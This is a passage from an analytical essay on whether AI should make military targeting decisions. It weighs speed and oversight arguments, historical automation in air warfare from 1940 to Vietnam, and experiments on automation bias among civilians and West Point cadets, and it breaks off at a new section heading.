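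The International Committee of the Red Cross argues on purely moral grounds in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) that machines should not decide who lives or dies, and it calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. This objection would hold even if the machines made fewer mistakes. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that experienced operators who know the law can use such weapons to serve the same aims as the people who want to ban them. If he is right about the number of lives saved, supporters of the ban have to explain why having a person decide matters more than saving those lives.

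### Speed and Boyd's cycle

The most common argument for handing decisions to machines is speed, and it usually draws on the ideas of John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and Air Force colonel. Boyd described combat as a repeating cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. A pilot sees an enemy aircraft turn, works out what the turn means, chooses a response and flies it. Her manoeuvre changes the situation, and the cycle begins again. If she completes the cycle faster than her opponent, he keeps responding to a position she has already left.

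Advocates of automation add that people slow the cycle down. "The changing character of war is speed," General David Allvin said at the same event as Kendall, according to the U.S. Air Force, though he wanted algorithms to work in teams with people. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, went further at a conference panel in September 2026. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports his view that people should begin in the loop of counter-drone defence and eventually move outside it. Epirus sells anti-drone weapons, so he has a commercial interest in the question. Still, when a swarm is seconds from a base, an officer who deliberates over each drone will be too slow to save it.

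Boyd's cycle implies less about other decisions, because the time for the whole cycle matters and the human decision may be a small part of it. Suppose the operations centre needs six minutes to identify the truck, eight to search for civilians and choose a weapon, two for an officer to decide and one to strike. Software that cuts the second step to one minute saves seven minutes. Removing the officer saves two at most, and also removes the person who would weigh the risk to civilians.

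Acting faster also doesn't correct a bad orientation. A crew that has mistaken a drainpipe for a rocket will only destroy the wrong truck sooner. Speed matters less for targets that can't move, such as bridges. Goldfarb and Lindsay treat the cycle as a useful simplification, because in a real headquarters the four steps run at the same time and feed back into one another.

In its note on AI, the Air Force warns of decisions made too fast for people to check. Critics repeated that warning about AI targeting at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

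### Tired people, jammed links and reckless opponents

Kendall flew in an F-16 under AI control in 2024 (Defense One, 2024). On 16 July 2026 he told a Mitchell Institute roundtable that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, the military should "let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026). In the Military Times copy of the story, he pictures a rifleman on an Army range deciding whether to shoot at pop-up targets, and says he can easily imagine AI being perfect at that task. He also says AI would never be tired or afraid. But he would require the machine to start out better than a person at their best.

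Kendall's claim is conditional, and the main difficulty is deciding what counts as "better". On a range, the people who built the targets have already decided which ones should be shot, so anyone can count the errors. But two officers who knew everything about the truck might still disagree about whether to hit it, because they gave *V* and *C* different values. Kendall's test is therefore easier to apply to identifying targets than to weighing civilian harm.

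A fair comparison also has to count the machine's failings. In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) considers human stress, uncertainty and organisational pressure alongside AI's fabricated outputs, misclassifications and opaque reasoning. A flaw in a model can appear in every aircraft that carries it, whereas fatigue affects one crew at a time.

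Jamming supports a narrower argument for automation. An enemy can cut the radio link to an uncrewed aircraft, and its software must then make the decisions or the aircraft must give up its mission. Wood and colleagues describe AI that takes over the last stretch of an attack when a weapon loses contact with its operator. But the same premise can support keeping people in the cockpit. *The Shifting Role of Human Pilots in the Future of Air Warfare*, an undated essay in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, cites jamming as a reason why drones cannot replace pilots. Jamming is a problem for remote control, but it does not show whether software or a pilot should take over, and an aircraft that loses its link can also fly home.

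The last argument on this side is that a force that waits for human approval may lose to an enemy that lets its machines act with little oversight, so it must loosen its own rules. The speakers on Hiatt's panel warned of fast and reckless enemy AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *Unmanned tanks, planes, battleships, and more*, Kendall similarly warns in the book *Lethal Autonomy: The Future of Warfare Whether We Like It Or Not* that the United States could fall behind if it does not transform its forces.

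This argument assumes that less oversight makes a force more effective. Less oversight makes a force faster, but may also lead to more wasted weapons, more attacks on friendly troops and more dead civilians. An air force facing a reckless attacker also doesn't have to reduce oversight of every decision. It could let software shoot down incoming drones and still have an officer approve each strike on a town.

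### Cheaper prediction and dearer judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in *International Security*, conclude that AI makes people more important in war. They reject the assumption behind the arguments so far, that people and machines compete for the same job. In their account, a decision has four parts: data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as what lies under the tarpaulin. Judgment specifies the payoffs, such as *V* and *C* for the truck. Machine learning has made prediction easier, which raises the value of good data and clear judgment because they are used together with prediction, just as people want more butter when bread gets cheaper.

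Their 2020 essay sorts military work by how much data it offers and how hard the judgment is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People do well: strategy and command |

Under the scheme, who decides also depends on whether a commander can state in advance what to do in every case. If she can, software carries out her judgment and authority moves to the top of the chain of command. Otherwise, someone must decide what to do about each prediction, and junior officers make more of those decisions.

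Judgment can become more valuable without anyone supplying more of it. An officer who reviews 10 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 48 minutes for each. If software raises the number to 200 and the staff stays the same size, she has less than two and a half minutes to think about each one, though each judgment may matter as much as before.

The larger difficulty is that AI now does more than predict. The Pentagon launched a system called Agent Network in June 2026. According to *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026), it continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds, while people still select the targets. Richards and Arrington also describe a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which software produced courses of action in under a minute, from data the vendor had prepared.

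To rank one plan above another, software must weigh lost aircraft, delay and civilian deaths against each other. A commander may state the weights, a programmer may set them, or the model may acquire them in training. The distinction between prediction and judgment still holds, because somebody's values decide the ranking. But the values may no longer be those of the officer using the software, and she may not know what they are.

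Software might also learn to predict a general's judgment from a record of his past choices, and for routine decisions it might usually be right. It would fail if his aims changed, as with the ceasefire talks, and nobody told it. Selecting from a machine's list is also a narrower task than making the list. An officer who picks the best of three options may never learn of a fourth, and Wood and colleagues warn that the way a system frames a choice can undermine careful thought about it.

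Goldfarb and Lindsay are therefore right that war needs human values, but this does not ensure that people in an operations centre will exercise more judgment. Richards and Arrington propose protecting that judgment by using AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while leaving largely intact the part that coordinates it and takes responsibility for it. They want the Pentagon to test this in one headquarters, and caution that a small staff may cope badly if its network is cut or it loses a section chief. These two parts may be hard to separate, because officers who have spent years assembling the information are often the ones who can tell when it is wrong.

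### Centaurs and minotaurs

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, popularised the term "centaur", after the half-human, half-horse creature, for a team in which people direct machines. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) describes the appeal of such teams as machine precision combined with human awareness of the situation. One of Scharre's examples is a radar-controlled gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. It could fire without help, but American doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement, to avoid hitting friendly aircraft or troops.

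Sparrow and Henschke expect many teams to resemble the minotaur instead, which has a bull's head on a human body, with machines setting the goals and people doing the physical work. They argue that AI has advanced faster than robotics, so armies will still need people to load guns and clear buildings after software can choose the targets. Faster combat also leaves commanders less time to decide. Soldiers tend to trust a system that is usually right, and if it detects more than they do, overruling it puts their comrades in danger, so they gradually come to treat its advice as orders. Sparrow and Henschke expect armies that accept this to win and others to follow them.

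A civilian example is the Amazon warehouse, where algorithms tell workers what to fetch and where to find it. The software scatters goods to save time, so the workers could not find them without its directions.

Sparrow and Henschke note that uncrewed systems have succeeded mostly in the air, where navigation is fairly easy and drones don't have to pick anything up. Software can therefore replace a pilot altogether, leaving no human for the machine to direct. An air force's minotaurs, or humans directed by machines, are more likely to be ground crews who arm jets on a schedule written by software, or pilots who fly to targets it assigns. If software sends an F-16 to a truck and the pilot has no time to check the target, the software has made the main decision.

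The prediction rests more on analogy than on military evidence. Unlike warehouse workers, soldiers have a legal duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that the radar-controlled gun is already a minotaur, because its operator is unlikely to contradict it. They also concede that the contrast is overdrawn. A machine might direct a squad while a human officer directs the machine, so whether the team counts as a minotaur depends on where one draws its boundary.

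Sparrow and Henschke find a strong ethical case for minotaurs, teams in which machines command people, because such teams may win battles and prevent deaths from friendly fire. One objection is that a machine cannot respect the people it sends to die. But Sparrow and Henschke struggle to state this objection in a way that does not also apply to human generals, who use soldiers for larger purposes too. They add that anyone who thinks it wrong for machines to command people should also find it hard to accept machines that kill people.

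### Which premises are empirical

Evidence cannot settle how many civilian lives a military advantage is worth, whether someone must answer for every death, or whether a machine may ever decide to kill. It can bear on these premises:

- People decide better than machines in situations that neither has met before.
- Commanders cannot state their values in advance for most strikes, because circumstances change too often.
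- Staffs that use AI produce plans that are more alike and easier for an enemy to anticipate.
- Officers who rely on software lose the quick insight that comes from practice, or never acquire it.
- The human decision takes up enough of the cycle that removing it would change who wins.
- Machines make fewer serious errors than people at their best, in combat as well as on a range.
- When a link fails, software on board does better than a pilot would, or than an aircraft that simply flies home.
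- Forces that accept less oversight fight more effectively, after counting their mistakes.
- Cheaper prediction leads people to spend more thought on judgment, and not just to approve more recommendations.
- People follow a reliable machine's advice so regularly that it works as an order.

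## Earlier automation in air warfare

Air forces had begun automating work by the Second World War, so historians can test some of these premises. None of the best-known cases was an experiment, and in some the decision moved to another person rather than to a machine.

### Fighter control in 1940

In the Battle of Britain the Royal Air Force had too few fighters to keep patrols in the air all day, so Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, relied on a warning and control network now named after him. Radar stations on the south and east coasts detected approaching German raids, and the Observer Corps tracked them inland, according to Cyber & Specialist Operations Command's *80 years on from the Battle of Britain* (2020). Reports went by telephone to operations rooms, where staff plotted them on a map table. A group commander chose which squadrons to send, and a controller directed the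 pilots towards the raid by radio until they saw the enemy and took over.

Machines decided almost nothing in the Dowding system. Radar did the work of lookouts, and some stations had an electrical calculator that turned ranges and bearings into map positions. Officers on the ground, instead of pilots, now decided where to look for the enemy. Pilots could no longer hunt for themselves, but they no longer wasted fuel searching empty sky. *Understanding the Dowding System*, by RAFFCA, an association of fighter controllers, credits the network with giving commanders at every level the tools to manage their part of the battle.

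The map table gave commanders better information, but that information could not settle their disagreement over tactics. Keith Park, who defended the south-east, sent up small formations quickly, while Trafford Leigh-Mallory, north of London, wanted to assemble large ones first.

The network was also vulnerable to bombing, which interrupted communications at the control rooms near the airfields. Controllers moved to makeshift rooms two or three miles away. Dowding wrote in his official despatch, *The Battle of Britain* (The London Gazette, 1946), that interception then became somewhat less efficient.

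Central information almost certainly helped, but it is hard to establish how much. Haynes' *Controlling the Battle of Britain* gives interception rates of over 90 per cent late in the battle, against about 30 per cent in the earlier fighting in France. Haynes is a popular publisher, so those figures need support from an official history. The comparison is also unfair, because the squadrons in France were retreating from one airfield to another. Saunders (2021) writes in *Dowding's despatch* that the despatch became the framework for the accepted story of the battle. Later books that agree with Dowding may therefore not be independent evidence.

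### The Norden bombsight

American bomber crews gave more control to a machine, the Norden bombsight, which joined a telescope to a mechanical computer. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Norden M-9 Bombsight*, the bombardier entered the wind, airspeed and altitude, and the computer worked out the aim point. A gyroscope kept the telescope steady. When the crew connected the sight to the autopilot, the bombardier's adjustments to hold the crosshairs on the target also steered the aircraft. The sight then released the bombs at the moment it had calculated.

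The pilot therefore gave up the steering to the bombardier and the machine during some of the most dangerous minutes of the flight, though he remained in command of the aircraft. *The socio-technical construction of precision bombing* (O'Mara, 2011), a doctoral dissertation at MIT, describes how this division created conflict over who controlled the bombing, and how the pilot's formal authority as commander settled it. The bombardier still had to find the target and choose where to aim. The machine gave the crew a better calculation, but they had to fly a steady course under anti-aircraft fire to use it.

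Wartime newspapers said that the Norden bombsight could put a bomb in a pickle barrel. But when American bombers attacked Schweinfurt in October 1943, only one bomb in ten fell within 500 feet of the target, according to the museum. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that 16 per cent of the Eighth Air Force's bombs fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point in 1943, and gives an average error of 1,200 feet. These figures are inconsistent, because if the bombs had scattered evenly around the aiming point with that average error, about 40 per cent would have fallen within 1,000 feet of it.

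Bombing accuracy later improved a great deal. A former bombardier's memoir, *An Eighth Air Force Bombardier Looks Back at Operations Analysis*, reports that less than 15 per cent of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of the target in October 1942, compared with more than 60 per cent in October 1944. Crews used the Norden bombsight at both dates, though early shortages forced some to use a less accurate sight, so the Norden explains little of the change. The memoir describes how operations analysts studied bombing results and looked for ways to improve them. Crews had also gained experience by 1944, and the German fighter force had weakened.

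In those years, whole formations began releasing their bombs when the lead aircraft did, and most bombardiers stopped aiming. This tactic displaced their judgment and left the aiming to a few selected crews, although every aircraft could have carried the same sight.

### SAGE

In the 1950s the United States automated much of what Fighter Command's plotters and controllers had done by hand. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) for the Air Force, which feared Soviet bombers with nuclear weapons. SAGE linked 23 sites in the United States and Canada and processed data from radars and weather reports, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*. An operator pointed a light gun at an aircraft on a screen to request information about it or give it an identification number.

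The computer tracked each aircraft and calculated how an interceptor could reach it. It guided the F-106 fighter mainly by sending a speed, altitude and heading over a data link to the aircraft's own computer, which passed them to the automatic flight controls and the cockpit display. Software took over choosing the course from the pilot and the ground controller. People in the centre still identified aircraft and assigned fighters to them. The pilot got precise guidance without a stream of spoken instructions, but he had less reason to work out the interception himself.

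Nobody knows how well SAGE would have worked in a war because, unlike the later Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, it never faced an attack. Its designers left good evidence of who was supposed to decide what, but exercises could not show how operators would have coped with a real raid or with nuclear strikes on their sites. By the time SAGE was fully operational in 1963, the main Soviet threat had shifted from bombers to missiles.

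The idea spread even though it had not been tested in combat, so wide adoption is poor evidence that a military system works. According to Volmar's Harvard dissertation, *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (2018), the Air Force started nearly two dozen computerised command systems in the late 1950s, and most of them descended in some way from SAGE.

### Missiles over Vietnam

Vietnam provides much better evidence, because there are records of how air-to-air missiles performed in both tests and combat. In the early 1960s, Pentagon planners expected fighters to find each other by radar and fire missiles at each other from long range. The F-4 Phantom, the main fighter of both the Navy and the Air Force, therefore had no gun. The missile took over the aiming after launch, and the planners had largely decided how pilots would fight before any pilot met a North Vietnamese MiG.

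The F-4 carried the radar-guided Sparrow and the heat-seeking Sidewinder. *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020), an article in the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, reports that operational tests had predicted hit rates of 71 per cent for the Sparrow and 65 per cent for the Sidewinder. Between 1965 and 1968, crews fired about 330 Sparrows and shot down about 27 aircraft, a success rate of 8 per cent. The early Sidewinder's rate was about 15 per cent. Nearly all the tests had used high-flying drones that did not manoeuvre, many with artificially strong radar reflections. Technicians had maintained the test missiles with unusual care, and when one failed, the testers blamed poor maintenance or a badly run test instead of the design.

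In 1968 the Navy ordered Captain Frank Ault to find out why air-to-air missiles were performing poorly. By that September, Navy and Air Force pilots had fired almost 600 missiles in nearly 360 engagements, according to War on the Rocks, an online defence journal. They scored about one kill for every ten attempts to fire. Ault's report, Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), divided a Sparrow missile shot into steps and estimated each step's chance of success.

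| Step | New missiles in tests | Fleet firings in the US | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar control system and missile both work | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Motor fires | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Crew make no critical error | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Fuse works | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| **Whole shot succeeds** | **0.57** | **0.23** | **0.13** |

Each total is the product of the four figures above it. In combat, 0.34 × 0.75 × 0.68 × 0.74 gives about 0.13. If combat crews had made as few errors as crews did in the American firings, the total would have been about 0.18. With their actual error rate but missiles that worked as well as new ones, it would have been about 0.39. On these figures, equipment failures lowered the total more than crew errors did. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but they were not entirely so, because firing from a bad position also makes it harder for the missile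 to hit its target.

Ault's team blamed poor reliability and maintenance more than design, but also found that the designers had optimised the missiles for high-altitude use against a large bomber that did not manoeuvre. Automating the aim had left the pilot with a difficult new judgment about when to fire. A Sparrow took about 5.2 seconds to prepare and launch, so he had to judge whether a turning MiG would still be within the missile's reach by then. The displays that might have helped him were down in the cockpit, where he could not read them while watching the enemy.

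He had also had little practice in air combat. In the decade before the war, an Air Force fighter pilot's standard six-month training period included more than 100 flights for attacking ground targets and only six for air combat. Angevine describes causes of this skill loss besides faith in missiles, including the competing demands of ground attack and a campaign to reduce accidents. The Air Force had lost 824 aircraft in 1951, and it later put strict limits on manoeuvres in training.

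Ault's report recommended an advanced school for fighter crews, and the Navy opened one, known as Topgun, at Miramar in California in late 1968. Students practiced combat against aircraft similar to MiGs in size and performance. By mid-1972 more than 200 naval aviators had trained there.

Before the bombing of North Vietnam stopped in 1968, Navy pilots had shot down nine MiGs and lost six aircraft in 13 months. Between January 1972 and January 1973, Navy F-4 squadrons shot down 24 and lost two, a ratio of 12 to 1. The Air Force shot down 48 and lost 24, or 2 to 1. Both services flew the F-4 against the same enemy, so this is as close as any of these cases comes to a controlled comparison. But training was not the only difference:

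- **Missiles.** The Navy's newer Sidewinder scored 23 kills from 50 shots. The Air Force's new version scored four in 31 attempted launches. The Air Force also relied more on the unreliable Sparrow.
- **Warning.** Navy ships off the coast ran a radar control service called Red Crown, whose controllers worked closely with Topgun graduates.
- **Experience.** Navy crews returned to combat for several cruises. The Air Force sent its pilots home after a year or 100 missions, and by June 1968 the average pilot facing MiGs had 240 hours in his type of aircraft, down from more than 500 in 1965.
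- **Formation.** The Air Force kept a four-aircraft formation in which the leader made most of the decisions and did most of the shooting. Navy fighters flew in pairs.

Angevine nevertheless considers training the key difference. Air Force F-4 crews named it first in interviews after the war, and Navy pilots described their fights with MiGs as "like Top Gun, only these guys weren't half as good". These accounts are good evidence that training mattered, but they cannot show how much of the improvement came from Topgun. The 12 to 1 ratio is also based on only two losses, and a third would have cut it to 8 to 1.

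The Navy won with F-4s that still had no guns, and 23 of the 24 kills came from Sidewinder missiles. Topgun had taught crews to avoid the Sparrow and to recognize when a missile would work, so they understood the limits of the automation they were using.

### Ground control and the Bekaa Valley

MiG pilots over North Vietnam fought in a Soviet style, in which a controller on the ground watched the radar and told the pilot where to fly and when to attack. The pilot decided little until he was close to the enemy. Most decisions were made by another person rather than a machine, but the method failed in the same way as some automation does, because it depended on the link between controller and pilot.

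The usual example of that failure is the air battle over Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in June 1982. Israel attacked Syria's anti-aircraft missile batteries there, and Syrian fighters took off to defend them. Israeli jamming cut many of the pilots off from their controllers. Israel reported shooting down more than 80 Syrian aircraft while losing almost none of its own in air combat. According to the common account, the Syrians lost because they had learned to obey instructions and could not think for themselves when the instructions stopped.

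The evidence for that explanation is weak. The totals come largely from the winning side. Israel also had better fighters, better-trained pilots, missiles that could hit an enemy from the front, and radar aircraft that directed its pilots. Syria might have lost badly even if all its radios had worked. To isolate the effect of the jamming, a historian would need records of which Syrian pilots had lost radio contact when they were hit, and how pilots who still had contact fared.

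Ground control had worked well 15 years earlier. In 1967 controllers guided North Vietnamese MiG-21s below American radar coverage until they were behind an American formation. The pilots then climbed, made one fast pass and left. According to Angevine, American fighters shot down only five MiG-21s from August 1967 to February 1968 and lost 18 aircraft to them. The MiG-21 pilots had a poor view of the battle and did better with instructions from controllers who could see more of it.

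The Americans copied part of the idea. From the end of July 1972, an Air Force centre in Thailand called Teaball combined radar with intercepted conversations between MiG pilots and their controllers, and radioed the enemy's position to American crews. The Air Force's kill ratio rose to almost 4 to 1, but the radio relay kept breaking down. The Air Force lost six more aircraft to MiGs after Teaball began, at least three while it was out of action. This suggests that crews depended on the link, though six losses are too few for a firm conclusion, and the loss rate during outages depends on how often the relay was down.

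### How far the analogy with AI holds

The Norden bombsight, SAGE's guidance and the Sparrow missile all automated calculation and control. After a person had chosen the target, the machine worked out how to reach it. Current AI also proposes targets and drafts plans.

Mistakes by targeting software are harder to detect than a bomb or missile that misses. Photographs showed where bombs had landed, and a pilot could often see that his missile had missed. If a missile destroys the wrong truck, there is no such sign of the error, and the strike may be recorded as a success. The Navy took three years to order Ault's review even though the Sparrow's failures were obvious, so an air force could take longer to notice bad targeting software.

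The lesson about testing still applies despite this difference. The Sparrow fell from 0.57 in tests of new missiles to 0.13 in combat, partly because opponents manoeuvred and crews made mistakes. A model that recognises trucks in clear test images may likewise do worse when an enemy hides them. The lesson about links also applies, since a squadron that loses its network loses the machine's help, whether that help is a compass heading or a battle plan.

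Automation also continues to move decisions between people. *Command in air war*, an MIT thesis, describes how aircrews once handled the whole sequence of finding and striking a target, but often performed only the last steps after air operations centres became involved in missions under way. The thesis warns that dividing the work can make accidents more likely, because people drift from procedures in quiet periods and then fail to coordinate when the pace rises. It concludes that technology has changed people's jobs without changing the basic principles of command. That conclusion concerned communications, sensors and weapons, and may not hold for software that writes the plan.

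It is less certain that Topgun's approach would work for models that rank strike options. Topgun's instructors could teach crews when to fire because engineers could measure the ranges and angles at which a missile worked. Engineers would find it much harder to chart the conditions under which a model's rankings are reliable, since its errors may depend on details that nobody thought to measure. Training would probably still help, but it is less clear what instructors should teach.

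The success of 1940 is even less reassuring. Fighter Command's map table showed commanders where the aircraft were and left them to think of a response, whereas a ranked list of plans gives them possible responses already in order of preference. Commanders in 1940 never saw raw information either, because staff filtered the radar reports and decided which ones reached the table, but they could question those staff.

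Critics of automation could cite the Sparrow, Schweinfurt and the Bekaa Valley, while defenders could cite Fighter Command, the Navy's Sidewinders and the MiG-21s of 1967. Both sets of examples would be accurate, but neither would show whether automation usually helps. Famous cases are also a poor sample, because historians write about disasters and triumphs more often than about an autopilot that worked reliably for 30 years.

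Before looking at the results, a fairer study would list every automated system an air force introduced in a given period. It would then compare units that received each system early with similar units that received it late. It would also need to record what else changed at the same time.

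## Experiments on how people use machine advice

Experimenters can give hundreds of people advice from the same machine, make some of it wrong on purpose and count who follows it, which historians cannot do. The results bear mainly on erosion, because the participants still make the decisions and the researchers measure how well they do so. The results also bear on Sparrow and Henschke's prediction that soldiers will come to treat a reliable machine's advice as an order.

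### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. An officer makes an error of commission if she approves a strike because software has wrongly labelled a truck as a rocket launcher. She makes an error of omission if she misses a real launcher because the software did not flag it.

The ethics article *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without looking at contrary evidence that is easy to find. In the strong form, the person knows about that evidence and follows the machine anyway. More time per decision might help an officer who approved a strike without opening the imagery, but it would help less if the officer had seen a hay trailer in the imagery and approved the strike anyway.

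Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting good advice. Disagreeing with software shows aversion only if the software was right, or at least more likely to be right than the person.

### Identifying friendly and enemy aircraft

In 2022 Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 directive, and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used a few features of an aircraft's shape to decide whether it was friendly or hostile (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*). Misidentification has killed friendly aircrew, including three people in two Patriot missile accidents in 2003 to which faulty automated identification contributed.

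Participants practised on five aircraft and learned after each whether they had been right. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft whose features were partly or wholly obscured. After most answers they received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Participants could then keep their answer or switch.

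The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time. In a choice between two answers, such advice is no better than a coin toss, but participants had no way to know that.

Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent at the lowest score, peaked at 25 per cent at middling scores and fell to 16 per cent at the highest. They liken this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own competence. On their interpretation, people who know a little about AI trust it too much, and people who know more learn when to doubt it.

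The curve alone does not show this, because it counts switches to right and wrong advice the same. Another result fits the interpretation better. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about half to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. The rest spoiled a right answer. But the experiment did not assign people their knowledge of AI, so those with more of it may have differed in other ways. There were also few people at the top of the scale, since only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

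The average participant correctly identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser with extensive training, so the experiment is weak evidence about an air defence operator who has practised the task for months.

### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

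| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |

Kahn and colleagues call the second row automation bias and the third algorithm aversion. They conclude that cadets are less prone than similar civilians to automation bias but equally prone to aversion. They argue that aversion can be just as deadly, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification.

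Both percentages are shares of all the trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could make the error of following wrong advice. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. These rates are about double the original percentages, and the gap between the groups remains.

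The aversion figures are less informative because they seem to include people who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change. If half the advice was right and people identified aircraft as well as they had during practice, cadets would have received right advice in 50 of every 100 trials and already been right in about 38 of those. A cadet would then have refused to correct a mistake in roughly 6 of the 44 trials counted as aversion in the table. The same calculation for civilians gives about 19 of 45. On these assumptions, civilians were much more averse than cadets, despite the near-identical percentages. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

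Cadets also responded to what the researchers told them about an adviser's quality. They switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as well tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Civilians hardly distinguished between the two. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as its text does, so the difference between the conditions is more reliable than the rates themselves.) Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it would be in a force that labels its software honestly. In the experiment, however, the two advisers were wrong equally often, so the cadets were relying on a label that did not reflect accuracy.

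West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and the researchers suggest this training may explain the results, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft, and people who know the answer are less likely to follow bad advice. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

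The cadets were all at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and answered three years earlier, before many people had used a chatbot. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, in return for a little course credit. None was an aircrew member or an experienced targeting officer. The exercise took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not show how trust might grow over months of good advice. It also could not detect errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider.

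### When a human check helps

A rule that a person must review a machine's answers reduces errors only if the reviewer removes more mistakes than she adds. Suppose software decides whether aircraft are hostile, and an officer can overturn each answer. Let *e* be the share of answers the software gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that she catches, and *a* the share of right answers that she overturns. Some of the software's errors survive, and she introduces new ones, so the team's error rate is

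*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*a*.

The software alone has an error rate of *e*. Review therefore helps only if *a* is below *ce*/(1 − *e*).

If software is wrong 5 per cent of the time, it makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 answers. An officer who catches 80 per cent of them corrects 40, but she cancels that benefit if she also overturns 40 of the 950 right answers, or 4.2 per cent. If she overturns 10 per cent of the right answers, the team makes 105 mistakes, compared with 50 for the software alone. With software that is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the same officer could overturn about 34 per cent of the right answers before cancelling the benefit, so a fairly clumsy reviewer still does some good.

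*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports five experiments by Carragher and Hancock in which participants judged whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from a simulated recognition system. Accurate advice improved people's judgments, but the teams never did as well as the system alone, because people overturned some of its correct decisions and failed to correct some of its errors.

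The cadets' results give a rough idea of where soldiers might fall. On the assumptions used above, *c* was about 69 per cent and *a* about 12 per cent. Reviewers like them would reduce errors if the software was wrong more than about 15 per cent of the time, and add errors if it was wrong less often. For the civilians to reduce errors, the software would have had to be wrong more than half the time. The cadets' threshold was probably higher than 15 per cent, because they had no time limit in practice but did in the test.

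These figures would not carry over directly to a real operations centre, because *c* and *a* depend on *e*. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with software that is always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. An officer who sees one mistake in twenty answers may stop looking for mistakes and catch fewer than 80 per cent of them. She would probably also overturn fewer right answers.

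An average error rate can also mislead. If software is wrong 5 per cent of the time overall but 30 per cent when trees hide part of a vehicle, an officer could review only the partly hidden vehicles. That works if somebody has measured where the software fails, and if its failures in war resemble those in the tests.

### Wrongful strikes and missed threats

The calculation so far treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose the officer reviews only recommendations to strike, so that *e* is the share of those recommendations that are wrong. Let *W* be the harm from a wrongful strike and *M* the harm from letting a real threat go. The expected harm per recommendation is *eW* without review and *e*(1 − *c*)*W* + (1 − *e*)*aM* with it. Review therefore helps if *a* is below *ce*/(1 − *e*) multiplied by *W*/*M*. The table gives that limit for an officer who catches 80 per cent of the errors.

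| Wrong recommendations | Equal costs | Wrongful strike four times as bad | Missed threat four times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.2% | 17% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 34% | No limit | 8.6% |

An officer who thinks that destroying an innocent truck is four times as bad as letting a launcher escape can reject one in six good recommendations and still do more good than harm. The same habit of doubt is dangerous if she is defending a crowded base against missiles, where she may have to accept almost everything that good software proposes. Nor can her review catch a launcher that the software never flagged, because she gets no recommendation to review.

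### Strike decisions by Israeli personnel

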